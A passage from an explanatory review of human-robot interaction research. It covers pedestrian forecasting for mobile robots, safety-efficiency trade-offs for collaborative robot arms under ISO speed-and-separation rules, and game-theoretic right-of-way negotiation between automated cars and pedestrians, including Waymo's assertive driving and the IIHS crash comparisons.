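Poddar and colleagues suggest that the errors were still too large for such a tight space. They also point out that S-GAN predicts the robot's path along with everyone else's. If the planner then chooses a different path, people may react to it and make the rest of the forecast wrong. The planner penalized departures from the predicted path, but its other objectives could outweigh that penalty.

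Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, tested head-on encounters with a faster robot, which had a top speed of 2 m/s. Ten people walked towards it in a total of 200 trials. Averaging the avoidance force over a two-second constant-velocity forecast had little effect on measured safety and no significant effect on people's ratings.

Basing the robot's avoidance on time to collision instead of distance had a clearer benefit, because the robot reacted earlier. Time to collision is a simple forecast that accounts for speed as well as distance. If a person is 4 m away and the gap is closing at 2 m/s, a collision is 2 seconds away. A basic forecast can therefore be useful even where a more elaborate one adds little. However, some participants interpreted this robot's near-stop in front of them as hesitation and found it uncomfortable.

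### Seeing people sooner

The residential-building study, *Look Further*, changed how soon a robot reacted. Its delivery robot drove along the middle of a hallway at 0.4 m/s and moved to the left when it detected an oncoming person 8 m away. In the alternatives, the robot slowed down, stopped or made a last-moment avoidance manoeuvre at short range.

Reacting early is especially useful for a slow robot. If a person walks towards it at 1.3 m/s, the two will meet in about 4.7 seconds from 8 m apart, but in 0.7 seconds from 1.2 m. This robot could move sideways at no more than 0.2 m/s, so it could shift by only 14 cm in 0.7 seconds.

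In head-on meetings, the 42 participants rated the robot that moved early safer and smoother than all the alternatives. They also rated it more polite than the versions that slowed down or kept going, but not significantly more polite than the one that stopped. At blind corners, no version was clearly better, because the walls hid people until they were close.

Early detection may not explain all of the improvement. The early-moving robot passed 0.45 m from the wall, compared with 0.65 m for the others, which left the person an extra 20 cm. Participants could also see it change lanes, and several said they felt reassured when a robot showed that it had noticed them. To isolate the effect of distance, the robot would have to make the same lane change from different distances and leave the same gap each time. In a pilot study with ten people, some found a lane change at 6 m uncomfortably close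 and others found one at 10 m confusing, which suggests that changing lanes earlier helps only up to a point.

### Why the cafeteria study pointed the other way

In the cafeteria study by Trautman and colleagues, planning on cooperation made emergency stops less common. That study differs from the tower experiment in several ways that could explain why cooperation helped only in the cafeteria.

| Study | People per m² | People's task | Robot | Top speed | Main measures |
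|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trautman and colleagues | Up to about 1 | Getting lunch | About 1.2 m tall, bulked out to be noticed | 0.3 m/s | Emergency stops, travel time |
| Stratton and colleagues | 0.16 | Building towers | Slim in Michigan, bulky in Toulouse | 0.3 m/s | Goals per second, ratings |
| Poddar and colleagues | 0.06 to 0.19 | Crossing a room | Self-balancing | 0.8 m/s (preferred) | Closest distance, time to goal |
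| *Look Further* | One person in a hallway | Walking 15 m | 1.25 m tall, 0.65 m wide | 0.4 m/s | Ratings, walking time |

Density probably explains much of the difference. The non-cooperative planner in the cafeteria was unsafe in most runs once there were about 0.3 people per square metre, nearly twice the density in the tower experiment. Results from sparser spaces therefore don't refute the case for cooperation in dense crowds.

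Cooperation also depends on the task. A diner who steps aside is briefly delayed, but a person who wants to put a block on the table behind the robot has to wait or reach around it. In Goyal and colleagues' hallway study, people mostly walked from one end to the other, and they did most of the avoiding around a similarly slow robot. That study measured avoidance differently, but the contrast suggests that people cooperate more when doing so doesn't interrupt their work.

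People may also take less notice of a small robot. In Michigan, they often ignored the Stretch and reached around it, and the robot sometimes got stuck near a table they needed. People in Toulouse were more likely to yield to the PR2. The two groups also differed in age and country, so Stratton and colleagues can't attribute the difference to size alone.

In *A Study in Zucker* (Day and Karamouzas, 2024), six people walked around a lobby with a robot 42 cm tall and a top speed of 0.5 m/s. When a collision was imminent, they were more willing to stay on course with the robot than pedestrians in other recordings were with one another. Two planners that anticipated people's movements did not improve people's speed, travel time or safety compared with one that drove straight ahead. Day and Karamouzas suggest that people quickly realised the straight-driving robot wouldn't react, so they made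 small adjustments early. The sample is tiny, but such adjustments would also explain why the robot that ignored people did well in the tower experiment.

The robot's top speed was 0.3 m/s in both the cafeteria and tower experiments, so it can't explain why their results differed. But it may help explain why the choice of forecast made so little difference in the tower experiment. At that speed, the robot could travel only 1.44 m in the 4.8 seconds it was predicting, so even a perfect forecast would have given it few useful options.

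The measures of success could also have changed the ranking. A robot that ignores people can reach many goals per second if they keep getting out of its way, but in the cafeteria each emergency stop would have counted against it.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could test these explanations by varying density, task, robot size and top speed independently. For example, they could put two or eight people in the same square (0.16 or 0.65 people per square metre) and have them build towers or just walk between the tables. The robot could have a slim or a bulky shell on the same base, and a top speed of 0.3 or 0.8 m/s.

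That makes 16 combinations. A balanced set of eight would be enough to estimate the separate effect of each factor, but some interactions between pairs of factors would be impossible to tell apart. With 20 groups for each of the eight combinations, as at each site in the tower experiment, the study would need 160 sessions, four times as many as Stratton and colleagues analysed.

Their participants could manage five rounds before getting tired, so a study could compare five planners. One could ignore people, another could assume constant velocity, and a third could deliberately underestimate people's speed. A fourth could truly compute everyone's paths together, which would test the cooperation assumption more fairly. The fifth could receive each person's next destination, which the researchers would know because they set the order of the towers. This would show whether a much better forecast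 helps before anyone has invented one.

Researchers would need to measure closest distances, emergency stops, each person's productivity, ratings and responsibility in every round. The operator who stops the robot shouldn't know which planner is running. If joint planning helped only in the dense groups, the cafeteria and tower results would both hold in their own settings. If people made room only for the bulky robot, designers could get more cooperation by changing the robot's body than by improving its forecasts.

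## Whether safety must cost efficiency when people work beside robot arms

Someone who works next to a robot arm usually reaches for the same parts in the same places all day, so their movements are easier to forecast than those of a diner crossing a cafeteria. The arm still has to be safe when the forecast is wrong, so factories commonly make it slow down or stop when a person comes near. In a busy workspace, this happens often enough to delay the work.

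Engineers who say that safety reduces efficiency could mean that a larger safety margin slows the work for a given arm, set of sensors and planner. They could also mean that no better design would make the arm both safer and faster. This second claim is much stronger, and it could be false even if every existing arm slows down as its margin grows.

### The best available trade-offs

Suppose an engineer tries three planners on the same robot arm and measures how long the arm takes to pack a part and how close it comes to the worker.

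| Planner | Time per part | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 0.3 m |
| B | 14 s | 0.6 m |
| C | 16 s | 0.5 m |

Planner C is slower than B and comes closer to the worker, so there is no reason to use it. Choosing between A and B is a trade-off, because the one that stays 0.3 m farther from the worker takes 4 seconds longer per part. A and B make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no available alternative is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

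A new planner can move the frontier. One that took 12 seconds and stayed 0.7 m away would beat B on both time and distance, and the engineer would keep A only for its speed. But a new planner that beat only C would show very little, because B already beats C. So when researchers report that a new method is both safer and faster than an old one, the importance of the result depends on how good the old method was.

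### How far away the person has to be

Speed and separation monitoring limits an arm's speed according to its distance from the nearest person, so that the arm can always stop before touching the person. The distance this requires is called the protective distance.

To calculate it, suppose the person starts walking towards the arm at the worst possible moment. The arm continues at its present speed until its sensors and software react, and then it brakes. The person keeps walking the whole time. The protective distance is therefore

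person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + arm's speed × reaction time + arm's braking distance + margin for measurement error

If the arm slows at a constant rate, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so its braking distance is ½ × starting speed × braking time.

Safety engineers conventionally assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s if the system doesn't measure their speed. Suppose the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react, can brake from 1 m/s to a stop in 0.3 seconds, and needs a margin of 10 cm.

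| Arm's speed | Time to react and stop | Person's travel | Arm's travel | Protective distance, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.99 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.59 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.175 s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.41 m |

Most of the distance comes from the person's movement. Slowing the arm helps mainly because it can stop sooner, which gives the person less time to reach it before it stops.

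The table also shows why safety limits speed when the equipment stays the same. If someone is working 0.59 m away, this arm can't go faster than 0.5 m/s. Better equipment with a reaction time of 0.05 seconds would reduce the protective distance at 1 m/s to 0.86 m. The original arm would have to slow to about 0.85 m/s for a person at that distance.

This method applies the view that safety must not depend on people's cooperation to industrial robots. It allows for the person moving in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s, however unlikely that is, whereas a 1% limit on collisions depends on how likely each movement is. The full calculation also allows for a hand reaching into the area before the sensors detect it. The method doesn't cover someone who lunges faster than 1.6 m/s or whom the sensors miss.

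### The standards, and limits on force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published this calculation in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that supplemented ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 brought the rules for sharing a workspace into the standard's second part, ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot installations. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that the distances in the standard are minimums, which installers have to increase to suit their sensors and the risks at a particular site.

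The standard also allows power and force limiting, in which the arm may touch a person but not hard enough to injure them. This too restricts speed, because the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed. A moving arm with an effective mass of 5 kg carries 2.5 joules at 1 m/s and about 0.6 joules at 0.5 m/s.

*Robust Human Motion Prediction for Safe and Efficient Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, 2019) compares limits on an arm's force, energy or speed with separation monitoring. The limits work even if the arm can't detect anybody, but they also restrict it when nobody is there. Separation monitoring lets the arm work at full speed until someone approaches, but it needs reliable tracking with very little delay.

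Which approach is faster depends on how often people are nearby. Suppose a force-limited arm always moves at 0.5 m/s, while one with separation monitoring moves at 1 m/s when it is alone and 0.25 m/s when someone is near. The arm with separation monitoring has the higher average speed if someone is near less than two-thirds of the time.

Limiting an arm's force does little to protect people if the arm is holding a blade, which can cut someone with a light touch. Separation monitoring can prevent that injury, but Lasota notes that working beside a robot with a sharp tool can be stressful even if the robot always stops in time.

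In other jobs, contact is part of the task. The Robot Report, a trade publication, described a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that helped a person put on a jacket. Its planner counted contact as safe if it would not injure the person, so the robot could move more efficiently. A planner that ruled out all contact might find no way to pull a sleeve up someone's arm.

### When the longer path is quicker

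An arm under separation monitoring can sometimes save time by keeping farther from people. Suppose it moves at 1 m/s, but the safety system slows it to 0.25 m/s near a worker. The direct path to the next part is 1 m long, and 0.6 m of it is close to the worker. The direct path would take 0.4 seconds for the clear stretch and 2.4 seconds for the rest, or 2.8 seconds in total. A 1.4 m detour that stays clear of the worker would take 1.4 seconds.

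A planner that minimises path length takes the direct route and has to slow down. Under the same safety rule, a planner that minimises travel time, including any slowdowns, takes the detour.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) combines a cost function that accounts for safety with a planner that changes the path as the person moves. In simulations and experiments with a real robot, this made the arm up to 60% more efficient than standard approaches, without making it less safe. An arm that rarely had to slow down would gain much less.

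### The 2015 experiment

The best evidence that people benefit as well is Lasota and Shah's *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). Participants shared a task with a robot arm at a 1.5 m by 0.5 m board with eight holes for bolts.

In the standard mode, the arm took the quickest path to each goal, and a safety system slowed or stopped it as the distance to the person shrank. In the adaptive mode, the arm planned its path to avoid the parts of the workspace where it predicted the person would be.

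| Measure | Adaptive mode compared with standard mode |
|---|---|
| Time to complete the task | 5.57% faster |
| Time when person and arm were both moving | 19.9% more |
| Person's idle time | 2.96% less |
| Arm's idle time | 17.3% less |
| Distance between person and arm | 15.1% greater |

In questionnaires, participants reported feeling safer and more comfortable with the adaptive arm, and more satisfied with it as a teammate. The arm also kept further away from them, and the team finished sooner. A task that took 10 minutes in the standard mode would take about nine and a half in the adaptive mode.

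The arm's idle time fell much more than the person's, but the arm's gain did not make the person worse off. In the tower experiment with mobile robots, by contrast, people's paths became less direct when the robot's became more direct. This difference may be partly because an arm and a person at a bench can often work in different places for a few seconds and then swap, whereas a mobile robot and a pedestrian may both have to get through the same gap.

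The standard mode, which corresponds to planner C in the earlier example, was a fairly weak baseline because it ignored the person when choosing a path and dealt with the conflict only once the arm and the person were close. The result shows that common practice can be improved, but not how much more improvement is possible. The standard arm also had a system to stop it before contact, so the extra distance is better evidence of a larger safety margin than of fewer injuries.

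Lasota later applied the idea to a robot that carried parts along a rail to someone assembling an engine, while another person crossed its path. The robot predicted where that person would walk and planned where and when to move, so that it could adjust early instead of making an emergency stop. He demonstrated the system in a test factory and measured its benefits in simulation, where it improved both safety and efficiency. The measures included how long the person waited and how long safety stops kept the robot still.

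### Choosing the task with the fewest slowdowns

An arm with several jobs to do can also avoid slowdowns by doing them in a better order. Faroni and colleagues developed a scheduler that learns which job will be interrupted least. The scheduler doesn't need to know the safety rules, which manufacturers often hide and the installer may set long after someone else has written the planning software.

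The scheduler records where the arm and the person are, where each is going and how much the safety system slows the arm. A neural network learns to predict the arm's average speed over the next 14 seconds, about the length of one job. Each time the arm is free, the scheduler predicts this speed for every available job and picks the job with the highest prediction.

The researchers first tested the scheduler in simulation, where it reduced the average time per job to 17.7 seconds, compared with 20.1 seconds for random choices. They then tested it with a real arm and a human operator. The arm picked up small boxes and put them in one of four larger ones, while the operator packed, inspected and refilled. The safety system had five speed levels for the arm, depending on its distance from the operator. The operator pressed a button at the start of each new activity to signal to the scheduler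 where they were heading.

In one version of the test, a new box immediately replaced each full large box, so the arm could always choose any of the four. In the other, full boxes stayed until all four were full, so the arm had fewer boxes to choose from as they filled.

| How the arm chose a box | Average time, all boxes available | Average time, full boxes stay |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.7 s | 24.9 s |
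| In a fixed order | 26.8 s | 27.1 s |
| Furthest from the operator at that moment | 24.5 s | 25.1 s |
| Highest predicted speed for the next job | 18.6 s | 20.2 s |
| Highest predicted speed over several jobs | 20.3 s | 20.7 s |

When the arm chose boxes at random, it averaged 60% of its normal speed, so a job that would have taken about 15 seconds without anyone nearby took almost 25. Choosing by predicted speed raised the average to 74% and cut the delay roughly in half. Picking the box furthest from the operator didn't help, because the operator had often moved by the time the arm got there.

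Planning several jobs ahead gave no further benefit, partly because the software often ran out of time before finding the best sequence. The operator might also have moved since the software began calculating.

These savings came without any change to the safety rules. Faroni and colleagues didn't measure how far apart the arm and the operator were or how safe the operator felt, although a higher permitted speed implies that the arm was usually further away. In the version with all boxes available, they also tested each method only once, for about 25 minutes, so the exact figures could change with another operator.

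The scheduler has to learn from the safety settings in use. When the researchers trained it in simulation on distances 20% too large, the average time rose from 17.7 to 19.3 seconds, which erased two-thirds of the time it had saved over random choices. An installer who changed the distances would need to retrain it.

### Keeping out of the person's work area

In *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation*, Liu, de Winter and colleagues (2025) address task selection and path planning together. In their scenario, a person and a robot arm clear 12 blocks from a table, and the arm must take six.

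The arm can avoid the person's hands by planning a new path many times a second. But when the researchers increased the replanning rate, the arm changed direction more often and took longer paths, and its planner more often failed to find a path in time. Checking whether the current path is still clear takes only 25 millionths of a second, so their planner checks constantly and plans a new path only when something is in the way.

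Above this planner is another that chooses the next block. It learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) from a score that it tried to maximise:

score = a × (block delivered) − b × (goal occupied by the person) − c × (number of new paths needed) − d × (distance from the chosen point to the nearest block)

The last term is there because the planner first chooses a point on the table, then assigns the arm the nearest remaining block. The third term steers the planner away from areas where the person is likely to get in the way. Suppose the arm would probably need four new paths to reach a block beside the person's hands, and none to reach one at the far end of the table. If a is 10, c is 2, and the other terms are zero, the block beside the person scores 2 and the far block scores 10. The arm would take the far block first and return for the other when the person had moved on.

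Liu and colleagues trained the system in simulation and compared it with taking blocks at random, in a fixed order, or whenever one was free. Over 20 simulated runs with each method, their system had the fewest failed attempts and needed the fewest new paths. It also coped better when the simulated hands moved all over the table instead of staying mostly in one area.

They then ran the trained system on a real arm next to a person, and it chose blocks outside the area where the person was working. This demonstration included no measured comparison. Fewer failures and new paths should save time, but they didn't measure how long the job took, and the simulated hands didn't react to the arm. The evidence for a gain in efficiency is therefore weaker than Faroni and colleagues' timings.

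### Slowing down can look like hesitation

People also form impressions of an arm from how it avoids them. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) tested this with 111 people and a real arm that picked up and placed objects.

Their planner predicts where the person's hand will be at each future moment and finds an imaginary flat surface that separates the hand from the arm. The arm must stay on its own side, at least a set distance from that surface. Every plan must also end with the arm at rest, so that the arm can stop before a collision. Because the planner uses predicted hand positions, it protects people less reliably than the 1.6 m/s calculation if they do something unexpected.

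The researchers therefore combine avoidance with an arm designed to limit the harm from a collision. They estimate that even at 2 m/s, a collision with such an arm has a 5% chance of causing serious injury. That is still a considerable risk if collisions are common, and each one also interrupts the work.

Each participant experienced four versions of the arm, which either sped up or slowed down to avoid them and kept either a short or a long distance. Participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly between versions. But they rated the arm about 0.3 points more hesitant on a four-point scale when it slowed down than when it sped up (p < 0.001). They also rated it weaker, more fragile and rougher when it slowed down. Distance had no clear effect on any of the ten qualities they rated.

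This is a problem for separation monitoring, which slows an arm as people approach. An arm that sped up as someone approached would need a larger protective distance, unless it was moving away from the person. Planning an early detour could help, since the arm might then avoid the person without slowing down.

The study doesn't settle whether people would feel safer, because the researchers left perceived safety and trust to future work. A confident-looking arm could still frighten people. The researchers also didn't compare how quickly the arm finished its task in the four versions.

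### Which repetitive jobs can gain on both counts

The evidence indicates that more safety means less speed when the equipment and planner stay the same. It also indicates that a better design can improve both, at least for structured work in which the person's activities repeat and the arm has some choice about where to go next. Lasota and Shah's experiment is the strongest support for this because it measured time, distance and people's sense of safety together.

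Having several boxes to choose from matters as much as repeating the task. In Faroni and colleagues' test, the scheduler cut the time per job by 25% when all four boxes were available, but by 19% when full boxes stayed in place. An arm with only one box to fill and one path to it could do little except wait for the operator to move.

Repetition helps because it lets the arm predict a person's movements further ahead. Lasota built a system that combines several prediction methods and learns which works best for a given task. Assuming the person would keep moving at their current speed worked well over short periods, while knowing the usual order of their actions could help over longer ones. When he randomised the order, the system stopped using the method that relied on it. Faroni and colleagues recommend their scheduler for structured tasks because it assumes the operator works in a fairly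 repeatable way.

Packing, sorting and routine assembly are therefore good candidates. Repair work where the fault differs each time is a poor candidate, even with the same arm and safety system, because the arm would have less warning of where the worker was about to reach. It could still react to the worker's current position, but would have to slow down more often.

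## Whether robot cars should give way or insist

When a robot car and a pedestrian reach a crossing at the same moment, one of them has to go first. The car can't work somewhere else in the meantime, as a robot arm with several jobs can. Developers commonly program robot cars to give way to pedestrians every time. This seems safest in any one encounter, but over many encounters it may teach people that they never need to wait.

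### Why someone would wait for a car

Suppose the pedestrian and the car each decide, once and at the same moment, whether to go or wait. Waiting delays the pedestrian by D seconds. If both go, they crash, and the pedestrian would accept a delay of up to C seconds to avoid that.

If the car goes with probability p, stepping out costs the pedestrian p × C on average, while waiting costs D. The pedestrian is indifferent between the two when

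p = D ÷ C

With a delay of 5 seconds and a crash cost of 5,000, this probability is 0.001.

| Chance that the car goes | Average cost of stepping out | Cost of waiting | Pedestrian's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 5 s | Step out |
| 0.0005 | 2.5 s | 5 s | Step out |
| 0.001 | 5 s | 5 s | Either |
| 0.002 | 10 s | 5 s | Wait |

A car known never to go first is in the top row, so the pedestrian has no reason to wait for it. On a busy street the car might never get through, which is a version of the freezing robot problem. But even a tiny chance that the car will go can change the pedestrian's choice. Counting a crash as 5,000 lost seconds equates it to only 83 minutes, which is far too little for a crash that could kill someone. If a crash counted as a million lost seconds, the pedestrian should wait even for a car that went just over five times in a million.

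Pedestrians can't be sure that a human driver is paying attention, so human drivers pose a threat without meaning to. It is also easier to learn how robot cars behave than how human drivers do, because someone who has worked out how one robotaxi behaves can predict thousands of others that run the same software.

The obvious objection is that the car must sometimes carry out its threat. Suppose a car doesn't give way with probability 0.002, and one pedestrian in 100 steps out without noticing it. The car would then hit someone in one of every 50,000 such conflicts. A fleet with 10,000 conflicts a day would hit someone every five days. Few regulators would accept this, and neither would anyone who thinks safety must not depend on people's cooperation.

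A car could instead threaten something milder, such as coming uncomfortably close and then stopping, but it would have to carry out the threat much more often. If the pedestrian would give up 10 seconds to avoid this, the car must do it more than half the time to make a 5-second wait worthwhile. If they would give up less than 5 seconds, the threat won't work even if the car always carries it out.

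Traffic rules can settle who goes first without anyone taking a risk. If everyone knows that pedestrians have priority at marked crossings and cars have it elsewhere, neither side gains by breaking the rule while the other follows it. But a pedestrian who is certain the car will brake can safely ignore the rule, so even a car with the right of way may need people to believe it will go.

### Sequential Chicken

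Real encounters last several seconds, so each side can watch the other and change its decision. In 2018, Charles Fox and other researchers proposed a model of this called Sequential Chicken, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes how the model works.

The model divides the pedestrian's path and the car's path into boxes, and time into turns. On each turn, the pedestrian and the car simultaneously choose to go slowly (one box) or fast (two boxes). Going slowly counts as yielding. They crash if both are in the last two boxes before the paths cross. The crash zone is two boxes long because a pedestrian or car going fast could jump over a single box.

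If the car is y boxes from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x boxes from it, the next turn has four possible outcomes:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | (y − 1, x − 1) | (y − 1, x − 2) |
| **Car fast** | (y − 2, x − 1) | (y − 2, x − 2) |

Each outcome is the start of another game, so the software solves the final turns first, then uses their values to solve the turns before them. At each stage it looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

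Suppose both cars are three boxes away. If both go fast, they land in the crash zone together. If both go slowly, they are two boxes away, and any move on the next turn takes both into the zone. They avoid a crash only if they choose differently. When a crash is far worse than a delay, each car's best strategy without knowing the other's choice is to yield about half the time, and they still crash in half of these cases.

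Both therefore have a strong reason to settle the matter sooner. In the model's solution, the probability of yielding on a given turn starts low and rises towards one half as they approach. The total probability that a player has yielded gets close to 100% but never reaches it, and the small chance that a player never yields makes the threat credible. Once only one side has yielded, the contest is over and both go fast.

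An extended version allows for players of different strength. A car facing a weaker pedestrian yields less often, while the pedestrian yields as often as before, so the car goes first more often. This may describe bargaining accurately, but it is a poor guide to who should go first, because it gives the advantage to whoever can do more damage.

### The first test with a real vehicle

Researchers had previously fitted the model to people playing board games, walking towards each other in a laboratory and meeting virtual cars. People in these studies behaved as if a collision would matter surprisingly little to them, perhaps because the settings were artificial. Soni and Fox's experiment was the first to use a real automated vehicle with human subjects. Twenty-seven people each walked across the path of a small one-passenger vehicle 20 times.

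The software could only choose between full speed and half speed. It did not steer around pedestrians, because the researchers had removed them from the images it used to find obstacles. A researcher rode in the vehicle, holding down a switch that cut the power when released. The researchers also capped the vehicle's speed at 0.2 m/s and had participants place one foot in every floor tile, which slowed them to around 0.4 m/s, less than a third of normal walking speed.

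Printed instructions told participants that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to go first. Participants would count as "dead" and fail that crossing if the researcher had to stop the vehicle for their safety. They had to complete a fixed number of crossings, so waiting used up their time.

The system recorded 572 moments when the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to collide, and the pedestrian then won the contest in 57% of them. This is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the researcher kept the contests close by starting the vehicle nearer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost.

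Between 4 m and 1 m from the crossing point, people became more likely to yield, much as the model predicts. Within the last metre, they nearly always yielded, whereas the model predicts they would yield about half the time. People rarely got that close without having already yielded.

The model fit best with a crash penalty of 3 seconds. The vehicle's own software used 100 seconds, based on earlier studies, and Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions for real traffic. They suggest that people were protecting their personal space as well as avoiding a collision. The model applies the same penalty whenever both players are in the crash zone, even if they don't touch, so 3 seconds could be the penalty for an uncomfortable near miss. Participants also knew that the vehicle was slow and that someone would stop it. The researcher made three emergency stops, and the participants in those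 trials said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The personal-space explanation is the most useful for designers because, if it is right, a car could discourage people from pushing in without endangering them. But in the simple game above, a penalty worth 3 seconds isn't enough to make anyone accept a 5-second wait. A faster or larger car might be more intimidating, but it would also be more dangerous if it misjudged the distance.

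Once the three people who tested the operator trusted the emergency stop, the threat of a collision no longer deterred them. Any car that people can rely on to stop has the same problem. Soni and Fox didn't compare their vehicle with one that always gave way, so it is unclear how much time their strategy saves or how quickly pedestrians learn to exploit a car that doesn't use it.

### Winning the merge but worrying the driver

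Drivers also negotiate over right of way, and an automated car can do this successfully while making the other driver uneasy. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* tested this with 20 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. They drove in pairs, with one car on a highway and another merging from a ramp. The researchers told them they would meet only each other, but in half of the 40 encounters the other car was automated and used a modified version of Sadigh and colleagues' leader-follower planner.

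During merges, the car already on the highway usually stayed in front, whether the other car was automated or driven by a person. Collisions occurred in about 3% of encounters with the automated car and 1% of those with a human driver, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Drivers spent significantly longer looking at the automated car, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of greater mental effort. The drivers also reported feeling safe less often at the end of a merge with it. Thirteen of the 20 drivers noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, although nobody had told them that colour distinguished the automated cars. One participant said the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another called the automated cars "aggressive, reckless".

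Of the drivers who noticed a difference, five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, while seven became more cautious. This is a problem for a planner that assumes the driver will follow its lead, since the same ambiguous movement could prompt one person to speed up and another to hang back.

The evidence covers only one planner, which the researchers had to retune for their simulator, and the participants were mostly students and researchers at a technical university. The simulator had no mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads to see the other car, but this was true with both kinds of partner and doesn't easily explain why people watched the automated car for longer. Other drivers need to be able to tell when a car is going to insist.

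### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began with very cautious cars. In June 2025, SFist, a San Francisco news site, reported that the cars had started to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as many human drivers do. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argued that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what people expect of other drivers. He also said the company's data indicated that the new behaviour had made the cars safer.

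*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Waymo was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, said that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive, and that the company could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. Drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they are not supposed to obstruct traffic either, so Waymo's cars now cross the line to get past the truck.

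Some of the reported behaviour is harder to defend. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign, but they couldn't issue a ticket because California law did not yet allow them to cite a car without a driver. Bindley saw another car change lanes without signalling. A resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at a junction without fully stopping, although the company says its cars are designed to stop fully.

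These cases involve different kinds of assertiveness. Moving off promptly when it is the car's turn shows other people that it will use its priority. Crossing a line to get around a truck breaks one rule to avoid breaking another. The U-turn served neither purpose and could have been a mistake. A company could eliminate U-turns like that one and still have its cars move off promptly.

People's reactions depended partly on whether they were in the car, on foot or behind it. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent passenger, used to avoid Waymos downtown because one had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now found them at least as good as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed alarmingly close to other cars. Marc Schreiber, who was on foot, was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had cleared the front of it. Cossette Drossler didn't want to wait behind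 a car making a full stop on an empty street, but she didn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when skipping the stop was safe.

Schreiber's experience is a counterexample to Margines's argument. A human driver might well have moved off just as early, but Schreiber had come to expect gentler driving from a Waymo. People will need time to adjust to each change of style, and until they do, they may find a more human-like car harder to predict.

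### Riders who wanted a bolder car

In China, some passengers had the opposite complaint. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 robotaxi riders in late 2025 and took 22 rides themselves. Most of the riders had used Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu.

Riders said the cars were too cautious. One said her car kept letting others go and that she had seen it stand still for more than 30 minutes. Another said that other drivers dared to cut in front because the robotaxi wouldn't compete for its lane. A rider in Wuhan complained that the car braked hard whenever someone changed lanes or overtook, since drivers there don't necessarily yield. Giving way can be uncomfortable for passengers as well as slow.

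One rider encountered two robotaxis that stopped facing each other at a turn, and each seemed to be waiting for the other to move. They stayed there for 10 or 20 minutes. Human drivers usually get out of such a standoff when one loses patience or waves the other through, but two cars running the same cautious software may have no way to decide which goes first.

Another rider complained that his robotaxi would drive an extra kilometre to make a legal U-turn when an ordinary taxi would have turned on the spot. He wanted the car to bend the rules slightly in some situations, as long as its passengers were safe, but didn't mention the safety of anyone outside the car. Others liked the caution, and some considered robotaxis safer than human drivers because they obeyed the law and never lost their temper.

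All 18 riders were under 30, and the interviews can't establish how common each opinion is. They also give only the passengers' side. A passenger saves time when the car insists, but the people around it may lose some. A company that adjusted its cars' driving style to passenger ratings would hear from Jeffries but not from Schreiber. The courtesy term is one way to include people outside the car in its objective.

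### Crash rates before the change

The best independent crash evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

The comparison is difficult because companies had to report even trivial scrapes involving automated cars, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard or might have. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles. The human figures exclude interstates and freeways, where driverless Waymos did not operate at the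 time.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

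The two rows for rear-end crashes cover only those with two vehicles.

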